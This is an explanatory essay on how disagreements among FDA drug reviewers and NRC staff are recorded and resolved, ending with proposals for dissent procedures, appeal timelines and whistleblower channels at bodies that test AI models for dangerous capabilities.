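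When nobody publishes the reasons for a decision, outsiders have to guess who made it. Analysts blamed Prasad when the FDA turned down Replimune's melanoma therapy in July 2025, but Richard Pazdur, the agency's longtime cancer chief, was reportedly involved instead. Prasad did reportedly influence the rejection that month of Capricor's cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA rejected it again after he left, perhaps because the reviewers shared his doubts. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, believes instead that his dislike of the therapy had influenced them. A published review showing what the staff first recommended could help decide between these explanations.

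### After Makary

The council appears to have stopped operating. Davis wrote that it had discussed applications "before May 2026", and internal documents that Reuters obtained describe it as dormant. As of November, the FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary resigned. It had approved 12 of the 22 drugs in the program, five of them after he left. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* reports that the two latest approvals had not gone through the council.

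An unnamed source told Reuters that companies could still apply for vouchers but that the agency was not processing applications. Two others said that career scientists were again in charge of review timelines, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. Officially, the program continues, and an FDA spokesperson said that career staff were still evaluating drugs with vouchers.

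The agency still has no permanent commissioner. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer, served as acting commissioner from May. In November the White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton, a presidential adviser (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). At the end of that month, the administration named Sara Brenner acting commissioner.

Brenner had belonged to the small group that oversaw the voucher program, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. In April 2025 she also told vaccine officials to delay their decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA has not announced that the council has ended, so she could revive it without creating a new program.

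## How often FDA reviewers disagree, and whether disagreement predicts safety problems

The disputes over rofecoxib, eteplirsen and teplizumab became known because somebody testified, filed an appeal or blocked a whole review team, so such cases are a poor guide to how often reviewers disagree about an ordinary drug. But the FDA has had to publish its reviews of newly approved drugs since the 2007 law, and researchers have used those reviews to count disagreements.

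### Disagreements in 174 approval packages

MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the approval packages for all 174 new drugs the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They first read the documents most likely to describe a dispute: the summary review, the office director's memo, the cross-discipline team leader's review and the medical review. Then they searched the rest of each package by keyword. One researcher extracted the data and discussed uncertain cases with two or three colleagues. The team counted a disagreement if reviewers or managers differed over whether to approve the drug, which patients should receive it, or the conditions of approval, such as warnings and follow-up studies.

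Forty-two packages (24 percent) contained at least one disagreement. For 12 drugs (7 percent), staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug. These included the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor, the breast cancer drug pertuzumab, and flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. In 10 packages staff disagreed about which patients the drug was for, and in 35 they disagreed about the conditions of approval. Of those 35, 20 involved follow-up studies, safety warnings or programs to manage risk, and the other 15 involved matters such as label wording. Some packages contained more than one kind of disagreement.

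MacGregor and colleagues also reported 155 "instances" of disagreement, 18 within a discipline and 137 between disciplines or with managers. The number of separate disagreements was probably lower. The tallies for the individual parties add up to exactly 155, which suggests that the paper counted a disagreement between a statistician and a division director, for example, once for each of them.

| Party | All instances | Over approval | Party opposed approval |
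|---|---|---|---|
| Division directors | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Medical reviewers | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Cross-discipline team leaders | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| Office directors | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Statisticians | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Clinical pharmacologists | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety reviewers | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemists | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Others | 13 | 2 | 0 |

Opposition to approval usually came from medical reviewers and statisticians, and never from office directors. Office directors sign the decision on most new drugs, so the FDA would normally have refused any drug they opposed, and it would not be in the sample. The lack of opposition from directors therefore doesn't show that they are more lenient. Safety reviewers argued mostly about which patients should get a drug and under what conditions, and only once about whether to approve it.

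Dissent sometimes came from outside the assigned team. One reviewer filed an unsolicited review of the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan (Entresto), and members of the regular disciplines disagreed with its conclusions.

### Fewer safety actions after disputed approvals

If dissenting reviewers tend to see dangers that their managers miss, the disputed drugs should have had more safety problems later. Four of the researchers and a new colleague tested this on the same 174 drugs in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023). They counted new or stronger label warnings, FDA safety announcements and withdrawals for safety reasons. The FDA had taken 253 such actions, affecting 98 of the drugs.

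After approval, the FDA took at least one safety action on 38.1 percent of the disputed drugs, compared with 62.1 percent of the others (relative risk 0.61, 95 percent interval 0.41 to 0.92). But the disputed drugs were more likely to have had a boxed warning from the start (47.7 percent compared with 31.1 percent, relative risk 1.53, 95 percent interval 1.02 to 2.30). Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement may lead the FDA to take precautions at approval that reduce the need for later action.

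The percentages allow a rough check of that explanation. If the 42 disputed drugs had matched the rates for the others, 13 would have had a boxed warning, instead of 20, and 26 would have needed a later safety action, instead of 16. Even if each of the seven additional boxed warnings had spared a drug any later action, that would explain a difference of only seven drugs, not 10. Other precautions could account for the rest. MacGregor and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 drugs with a dispute over approval came with a required follow-up study or a risk management program, but they did not report how common these were among undisputed drugs.

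Other explanations are less flattering. A drug that already has the most prominent warning has less room for a stronger one. Disputed drugs may also have had fewer users, which would make rare injuries harder to detect. And counting safety actions measures the FDA's decisions rather than the number of patients injured. Rofecoxib would have looked safe by this measure in the years when it was causing heart attacks but had no new warning.

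The comparison also groups disputes over label wording with recommendations to refuse the drug. With only 12 drugs in the refusal category, a separate analysis could detect only a very large difference. Later warnings can't show whether a reviewer was right that a drug doesn't work, because an ineffective but harmless drug would never need a safety action. Lack of effectiveness was the main objection to eteplirsen and aducanumab.

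The timing of an approval may be a better warning sign. The scoping review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes a study by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that after Congress introduced user fees in 1992, approvals clustered just before the review deadlines, and that these approvals were associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on the market. A reviewer under a deadline has less time to find problems and write down objections.

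### Refused drugs and unwritten objections

Both counts of reviewer disagreement leave out every drug that the FDA refused and never later approved in that period. This could make dissent look less useful than it is. Suppose reviewers object to 40 drugs, and managers refuse the 28 with the most serious problems and approve the other 12. If those 12 later prove safe, a researcher who sees only the approval packages will conclude that the objections predicted nothing, even though the best-founded objections kept 28 drugs off the market. The counts also leave out dissent from reviewers who wanted to approve a drug that managers refused.

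In 2025 the FDA began publishing complete response letters, which explain its refusals. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that researchers and former FDA officials praised the decision. Readers can now compare the agency's reasons for a refusal with the sponsor's account. But the letters give the agency's position, not each reviewer's recommendation, so nobody can use them to count how often staff disagreed with a refusal. The FDA would have to publish the reviews, or at least the summary review, to make that count possible.

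George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug center, argued that the letters made advisory committee meetings on individual drugs redundant. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner who now heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, disagreed. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale pointed out that the FDA often asks committees to help settle its internal disagreements, which a letter that comes after the decision can't do.

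MacGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the counts also omit unrecorded objections, so the true share of drugs with a disagreement may be higher than 24 percent.

### One review instead of many

Counting disagreements became harder around 2019, when the FDA began replacing the separate reviews by each discipline with a single "integrated review". The agency defended the change, according to TechTarget, by saying the new format would better "communicate the basis for the regulatory decision". That is plausible, because separate reviews repeat much of the same material, and a doctor who wants to know why the FDA approved a drug may have to piece the answer together from several long documents. A combined review can also put a dispute in the main discussion, where readers are more likely to find it than in one discipline's file.

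Critics thought the format would hide disagreement. Herder, Morten and Doshi (2020), in *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration*, argued against replacing the individual reviews, and MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the agency would keep publishing disagreements as the law requires. TechTarget reports that universities and health care companies also asked the FDA not to adopt the format. Harvard physicians Benjamin Rome and Jerry Avorn wrote of "fundamental threats" to drug evaluation, though they also worried about pressure to approve drugs without randomized trials.

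The critics have the stronger argument. With separate reviews, a reader can compare the statistician's conclusion with the medical officer's and notice a conflict even if no manager mentions it. In a combined document, a reader can see the conflict only if its writers and editors describe it. The summary review must still include disagreements, but a manager writes it and may describe an overruled reviewer's argument in a way she wouldn't recognize.

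The FDA could publish an integrated review and still attach a signed recommendation from each discipline. Researchers could also repeat MacGregor's count on newer approvals. If the share of packages with a recorded disagreement has fallen far below 24 percent, either reviewers now agree much more often or the new format leaves out their disagreements.

### What staff reported in surveys

Anonymous surveys can reveal objections that are missing from the agency's files. In the earliest well-known one, Lurie and Wolfe of Public Citizen surveyed the physicians who review new drugs, out of concern that user fees and a 1997 law that sped up reviews had weakened the agency's standards. The title of their report, *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*, summarizes the physicians' answers.

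Janet Rehnquist, then the inspector general of the health department, surveyed the drug center's reviewers for her 2003 report on drug reviews. She asked whether they had felt pressure to approve or recommend a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Nearly 400 replied, a little under half of those she asked, and 18 percent said they had felt such pressure.

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a questionnaire to almost 6,000 FDA scientists, and about 1,000 answered. Nearly a fifth of them said they had been asked, for nonscientific reasons, to leave out or change technical information or their conclusions in a scientific document.

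These results are hard to generalize because people with a grievance are more likely to respond. If no nonrespondents had experienced such pressure, the true shares would be about 8 percent in the inspector general's survey and 3 percent in the later one. Even 8 percent would be dozens of drug reviewers. The answers also depend on what each reviewer considers pressure, and a manager who argues hard for approval may believe he is only doing his job. Because the surveys count people rather than drugs, comparing them with the recorded disputes can't show how many disputes went unrecorded.

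### When advisers wanted stronger safety measures

Advisory committees offer another comparison, because their members see much of the evidence and vote in public. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), by Audrey Zhang and other researchers, examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, usually because it did not approve a product that the committee had supported.

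When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees about safety, it was usually less restrictive than they had advised. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 27 of the meetings were about adding warnings, restricting a product's use or withdrawing it. The FDA went against the committee after 13 of them, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken the recommended action within a year. Zhang suggested to BioWorld, a trade publication, that the agency wanted to preserve its credibility. That would explain both patterns, because approving a drug too early can embarrass the FDA, and so can adding a warning to one it has already declared safe enough to sell.

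A later count is more favorable to the FDA. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined votes by drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 and tracked the agency's actions until November 2022. By then the FDA had acted in line with 23 of 26 safety votes. It declined to follow the other three, which were to contraindicate steroid injections into the spine for pain, change the dosing instructions for acetaminophen, and stop over-the-counter sales of inhaled epinephrine.

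The length of follow-up probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, though they also cover different years and the earlier one included medical devices. Rofecoxib's label changed 14 months after the committee meeting on the VIGOR trial, which counts as inaction under a one-year limit but as action under Daval's method. The FDA therefore seems to accept most safety advice eventually, but it often takes more than a year, while patients keep using the drug under the old label.

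The agency now asks for such advice less often. Daval and colleagues found that it held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. It held seven in 2025, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA went against three of the seven votes that year, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs that the advisers had opposed and refused one they had supported, but three decisions are too few to establish a trend. The drop in meetings matters more for dissenters, because a meeting may be the public's only chance to hear a reviewer's objection before the decision.

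### Spreading the power to approve

*Diffusing authority to make drug approval decisions at the US Food and Drug Administration* proposes spreading the authority that individual officials now hold over approvals and refusals, and making the process more transparent when they disagree. Recent events have strengthened the case for this idea. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, called Vinay Prasad's refusal to review Moderna's flu vaccine a "fiat" decision in BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*. The Associated Press reported that even senior FDA officials were unsure who had the legal authority to sign off under the voucher program.

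If approval had required the agreement of two or three senior career officials, the FDA would probably have refused eteplirsen in 2016, because Ellis Unger and John Jenkins both opposed approval, which Janet Woodcock supported. Peter Marks could not have expanded the approval of Elevidys over the objections of two senior colleagues. Aducanumab would probably still have been approved, since most of the senior officials at the decisive meeting supported it and only the head of biostatistics clearly objected.

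The teplizumab case shows how sharing authority can go wrong. The voucher council voted as a group, but its members were political appointees, and it left no public record of how they voted. Dividing power among such people does little to protect a reviewer's judgment and can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Woodcock, by contrast, signed her decision on eteplirsen and explained it at length, though it may have been wrong.

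A rule for sharing authority must also specify what happens when officials cannot agree. If the Office of New Drugs and the drug safety office must both consent before a drug goes on sale, a deadlock keeps it off the market. Requiring both to consent to a withdrawal means a drug stays on sale during a deadlock, which is roughly what happened with rosiglitazone in 2007. Giving every discipline a veto over approval could have blocked or delayed some of the 12 drugs in MacGregor's sample whose approval was disputed. One of the 12, pertuzumab, is now a standard treatment for a common type of breast cancer.

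Sending disputed approvals to an independent panel would avoid a veto. Herder's *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes a precedent for using outside experts on a large scale. After Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, the FDA enlisted the National Academy of Sciences to help judge drugs already on the market. The academy assembled 180 specialists in 30 panels, and the program had assessed more than 3,400 drugs by the time it ended in the early 1980s. That pace would not suit a drug with a review deadline, but there would be far fewer cases, since twelve disputed approvals in five years is between two and three a year. Disputed refusals would add to that number, but nobody outside the agency can say by how many until the FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it turns down.

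## How AI testing bodies could protect internal disagreement

A new drug stays off the market while FDA reviewers argue about it, until somebody signs an approval. Most organizations that test artificial intelligence (AI) can't hold back a model in this way. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let outside specialists test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, but the company usually decides for itself whether and when to release the model. A tester who thinks a result is wrongly reassuring may have only days to convince her colleagues.

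### Who tests AI models, and with what powers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. It tests models before and after release with the developers' consent, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, grew out of an institute that signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Those agreements gave the government early access to new models but no veto. METR, a nonprofit in California, also depends on developers for access before release.

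The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers date from August 2026.

A developer that gives testers access to a model can also ask to see what they write. In August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other reports. Such a review can keep trade secrets unpublished, but it could also give the company a say in how a report describes a disagreement among the testers.

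Test reports normally present one set of conclusions, so a reader can't tell whether everyone on the team shared them. The AI Act has no procedure for evaluators who disagree with each other. Commission officials can object in writing to an order they consider irregular, and their superior must then reply in writing, but that rule doesn't cover disagreements about how to interpret a test.

### Objecting before the signature

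The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, offers a more developed model, and the FDA's device center drew on it. The NRC separates objections to a draft, called non-concurrences, from objections to a position the agency has already adopted, called differing professional opinions. It revised both procedures in March 2026, mainly to make them faster.

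NRC (2020), a directive on non-concurrence, gave employees the right to refuse to endorse a draft they had written, contributed to or reviewed. An employee normally had to discuss the problem with her supervisor first. She then filled in a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and the changes she proposed, and her supervisor could add comments. A coordinator summarized the issues and sent her the summary to correct, so that managers would respond to the argument she had made. The manager one level above the person signing the document approved the response.

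The document normally had to wait for that response, though in rare cases the signer could go ahead sooner after consulting the head of the office that ran the program. The completed form also went back to everyone who had already endorsed the draft. They could withdraw their support after reading it, so a late objection could still change a colleague's mind. At the FDA, Tristan Massie's criticism of aducanumab went to the advisory committee as an appendix to a document that favored the drug.

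The NRC procedure had gaps too. The manager who approved the response worked in the same chain of command as the signer. If the employee eventually endorsed the document, the final version did not show her objection, although the form stayed on file. She could ask for the form to be made public, but managers decided whether to release it.

The NRC has released some non-concurrence forms even when the dispute ended without agreement. In one, *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), the employee still objected at the end. A note on the form distinguishes her personal views from the agency's official position, which appears in the last part. Such a note addresses the FDA's worry in 2004 that the public might mistake Andrew Mosholder's conclusion for the agency's own. Objections can also reach the commissioners who head the NRC. In a paper on changes to reactor inspections, staff told the commissioners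 that they had taken a non-concurrence into account while writing it.

### Challenging a settled position

For positions the agency had already adopted, NRC (2023) set up a longer process with a panel of, normally, three people. The chair usually came from a different office, and no member could have authority over the dissenter. As far as possible, the agency also excluded anyone who had helped form the disputed position. The dissenter could suggest panel members, and one of the people she suggested was normally chosen.

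The agency aimed to finish in 135 business days, or about six months. This allowed 10 days to screen the objection, 10 to try to settle it informally, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision.

The panel's advice was not binding. The head of the office or region where the disputed document originated, or a deputy, made the decision and had to explain it in writing. So the NRC had people outside the dissenter's chain of command examine the evidence, but left the decision with the office she was challenging. An employee who lost could appeal to the agency's top staff official, or in some cases to the commissioners, and was supposed to focus on technical flaws in the decision. Ellis Unger had asked the FDA commissioner for that kind of scientific review of eteplirsen and did not get it.

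Contractors could also file a differing opinion, but they could not appeal. If a contract had too little money left to cover the time needed to prepare one, the agency could add funds. The program did not accept anonymous opinions, but an employee who feared for her career could ask a manager to file on her behalf and keep her name confidential. These provisions would suit AI testing, where contractors and small outside teams may do much of the work.

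### Few cases and much fear

Staff rarely use either procedure. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and handles about 10 or fewer formal objections. Mike King, the top staff official, did not say how many of those objections changed a decision. The low count could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements by talking, or that many people prefer to keep quiet.

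There is some evidence that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fear the consequences of dissent. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had raised objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought they had missed promotions. Only 32 percent said that managers had fully considered their views before deciding. Like the FDA surveys, this one may overstate the problem, and a poor review after an objection is not always retaliation. But the agency's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about performance reviews.

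*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a critical account by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15 percent of staff said they would use the differing opinion program to raise a safety concern, and 53 percent said their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process. Some staff may simply have preferred an informal route.

The NRC studied the problem itself. Renee Pedersen, who had run both programs for many years, wrote the 100-page study and retired the month the agency circulated it, according to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). Congress later required the agency to account for its response, which it did in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

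The agency also reviewed how the procedures worked. For *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns from interviews, surveys and earlier reviews. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the process was effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about the time it took. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge, because managers wanted to spend fewer hours on a review that staff wanted improved.

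Harrison recommended keeping the process open to everyone eligible and matching the effort to the importance of the issue. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the agency should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserved a formal answer. That is a fair reason to keep them, but it is a low standard for an agency that regulates reactors. Harrison himself thought it a failure if a well-founded objection did not change the outcome.

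### From 135 days to 21

Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days. The agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15, and to finish differing professional opinions in 11 to 21. Two trial runs, both non-concurrences, averaged 7.5 business days, according to Nuclear News. The agency expects to save time by ranking each issue's importance for safety, checking whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and freeing the assigned staff from other work.

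Congress and President Trump both pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to work faster. *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from the nuclear policy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, recommended basing the response to an objection on its significance for safety and adding ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

Freeing reviewers from other work is the most convincing of these changes, since it shortens the wait without shortening the review. Ranking objections is riskier because someone has to judge their importance before anyone has examined them properly. The managers who thought a label change had settled rofecoxib's heart risk would probably have treated David Graham's study as a repeat and ranked it low. Two trial runs are too few to show that the faster process catches mistakes as reliably as the old one.

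### Legal protection for AI testers

A tester's legal protection depends on who employs her and where. Staff of the US center are federal employees, so the whistleblower law that covers FDA reviewers generally covers them too, with the same limits on giving company secrets to the press. British civil servants can rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 if they reasonably believe, for example, that someone's health or safety is in danger. They lose that protection if the disclosure is a crime, which could matter to testers who handle classified material.

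California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects a developer's employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions do not cover contractors or people who work for an outside evaluator.

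Senator Charles Grassley, a critic of the FDA in several of these disputes, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His bill covered independent contractors as well as employees. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors, their staff and former workers who report breaches of the laws it covers, including the AI Act, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public.

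Even a broad whistleblower law may not help with an ordinary scientific disagreement. A statistician who thinks her colleagues have understated the uncertainty of a test may not have found a violation, and she may be unable to show that the model is dangerous, because her complaint is that nobody knows yet whether it is. For such disputes, the testing body's own rules matter more than whistleblower law, which mostly helps after those rules have failed.

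### Six safeguards

The FDA's experience suggests six safeguards for AI testing bodies. Most are based on existing rules or proposals, but applying them to AI testing is largely an inference from the drug and device cases.

| Failure at the FDA | Safeguard for an AI testing body | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Managers pressed Graham to change a draft that no rule protected | Each tester signs her own analysis, and nobody else may edit it or remove earlier versions | US law protects final drug reviews; keeping drafts is an inference |
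| Tracy Beth Høeg blocked teplizumab without leaving a written argument | The report waits until whoever overrules a tester has answered her in writing | FDA rules require reasons; the NRC normally makes the document wait |
| Janet Woodcock settled a dispute over eteplirsen in which she was a party | Somebody outside the disputed chain of command judges the science | GAO sought more independence at the FDA, and its own appeal board suggested an expert panel |
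| A new analysis sends an FDA appeal back to the original manager | The judge accepts new analyses of existing data and gives the other side a short time to reply | Inference |
| The public saw Graham's report only after Merck had withdrawn rofecoxib | The body publishes a summary of each dispute by a fixed date | The 2007 law sets dates for new drugs; Harrison recommended more openness about outcomes |
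| The FDA recorded device scientists' messages to Congress and lawyers | Testers can send confidential data to a named outside official, and their employer may not monitor the channel | SB 53 requires an internal channel at large developers; extending the idea to outside testers is an inference |

A permanent record of every draft could make testers cautious, because people write more freely when they can throw a bad first attempt away. The rule on keeping drafts could therefore begin when a tester circulates an analysis for comment. Graham and Mosholder had both reached that point when managers tried to change their conclusions. The tester could still revise her work, but a later reader would see what changed and who asked for it.

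An independent judge is harder to find in a small organization, where everyone may report to the same director. Testing bodies could agree to judge each other's disputes, if the developer's access agreement allows them to share the data. Governments could also keep a list of specialists they have already checked for conflicts of interest. The judge should make the final decision about what the evidence supports. If the judge only advised the director involved in the dispute, the process would have the same weakness as the FDA's panels.

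The judge would have power over the testing body's report, but not over the release of a model. That is less power than the FDA has, but a developer that wants to cite outside testing needs the report. If the body refuses to call a disputed result reassuring, the developer has to release the model without that reassurance or wait for an answer.

The protected channel needs a recipient who can act on a warning. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, regulators and an independent organization. An outside tester needs a similar channel, because her employer may depend on the developer's goodwill. Her confidentiality agreement should name the recipient, so that she does not have to guess whether a warning would break it.

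### A disputed result three weeks before release

Suppose a testing body runs a new model 100 times through a simulated break-in at a company. The developer has promised stronger safeguards unless the test rules out a success rate of 10 percent or more. The model succeeds three times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. With 15 business days left before release, the draft report concludes that the model's success rate is below the limit.

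A statistician on the team then finds that 40 of the runs crashed and that her colleagues counted them all as failures. Without those runs, the model succeeded three times in 60, or 5 percent of the time, and the interval is 1.0 to 13.9 percent, so the test no longer rules out a success rate of 10 percent. Her manager replies that the model may have caused the crashes by typing faulty commands, in which case they are real failures.

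Each of them could be partly right. If faulty test software caused 15 or fewer of the crashes, leaving those runs out keeps the upper end of the interval just below 10 percent. If it caused 16 or more, the reassuring conclusion no longer holds. So somebody has to read the logs, as Thomas Marciniak read the case records of the RECORD trial.

The team should then repair the software and repeat the runs that the software spoiled, but not those that the model spoiled. That would bring the total back to 100. One more success would make four and put the upper limit at 9.9 percent. Two more would make five and put it at 11.3 percent, and the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards.

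The FDA drug center's fastest formal appeal takes about 50 business days, so the statistician would get her answer seven weeks after the release. Her recalculation might also have to go back to the manager first. FDA policy allows the drug center's director to decide that a dispute justifies missing a review deadline. The head of a testing body usually cannot move a developer's release date, so its appeal procedure has to be shorter.

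| Stage | FDA panel, business days | Possible AI procedure, business days |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the case | 5 | 1 |
| Appoint the reviewers | 5 | 1 |
| Examine the evidence | 35 | 6 |
| Decide and give reasons | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 10 |

The ten-day version is an illustration, though it is close to the NRC's new goals and slower than its two trial runs. To save 40 days, the testing body would have to stop debating whether a case is serious enough and accept any signed objection that could change the report's conclusion. It would choose reviewers from a list prepared in advance instead of assembling a new panel. One or two people would examine a single question, with no time to design a new test or consult widely. Any further appeal would wait until after the release.

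Those cuts would make mistakes more likely. Six days is enough to read 40 logs and repeat some short runs, but not to settle whether the simulated company resembles a real one. If the statistician's objection were of that kind, the reviewers should say they could not resolve it in time, and the report should describe the result as disputed.

Even ten days may be too long. METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in only three weeks in April 2025. If a tester has 15 business days and finds a problem on the twelfth, an orderly appeal can't finish before release. The testing body should send the developer the signed objection within a day, along with the manager's reply if there is one. The developer might still release the model, but it could not later claim to have heard only the reassuring result.

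### Hazards, access and false alarms

A public account of a dispute could help someone misuse a model. If the statistician listed the commands that had succeeded, she might be publishing instructions for a break-in. The body can usually describe the disagreement without such details. In her case, it could report the 40 crashed runs, the two ways of counting them and the two different intervals. The NRC has a similar problem with security information about nuclear plants, and it can remove sensitive passages before releasing a form. A full version should still go to officials with clearance. Somebody other than the manager in the dispute should decide what to remove, because the manager could easily call a passage dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

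Losing access is a harder problem. A developer that lets testers in voluntarily can stop doing so, or choose an evaluator that keeps its disagreements private. Strict rules would protect nobody if the testing body had no models to test. The rules would be safest if several bodies adopted them together and wrote them into their access agreements before any dispute arose. Such an agreement would let the developer correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but not delete a tester's conclusion. Publication could also wait, perhaps until 30 days after release, as with the FDA's files on new drugs. The AI Office is less likely to lose access because it can demand it by law.

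Some objections will be wrong. When outside experts re-examined RECORD, they did not find the one-sided errors that Marciniak had suspected. A mistaken warning about an AI model could delay a useful product or frighten the public, and a developer could lose sales over a counting error. Publishing the answer beside the objection would limit the damage, and so would requiring the objector to say what evidence would change her mind. In the example, she could say before anyone repeated a run that she would accept the original conclusion if the new runs produced no more than one success.

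The NRC's thousands of employees and decisions produce about 10 cases a year or fewer, which gives little support to another fear managers may have, that an easy procedure would attract a flood of complaints. Fear of retaliation may partly explain the low number, so a testing body that protected its staff better should expect proportionally more cases. Even so, a small team that tests a few models a year would probably have few enough disputes to answer each one in writing.
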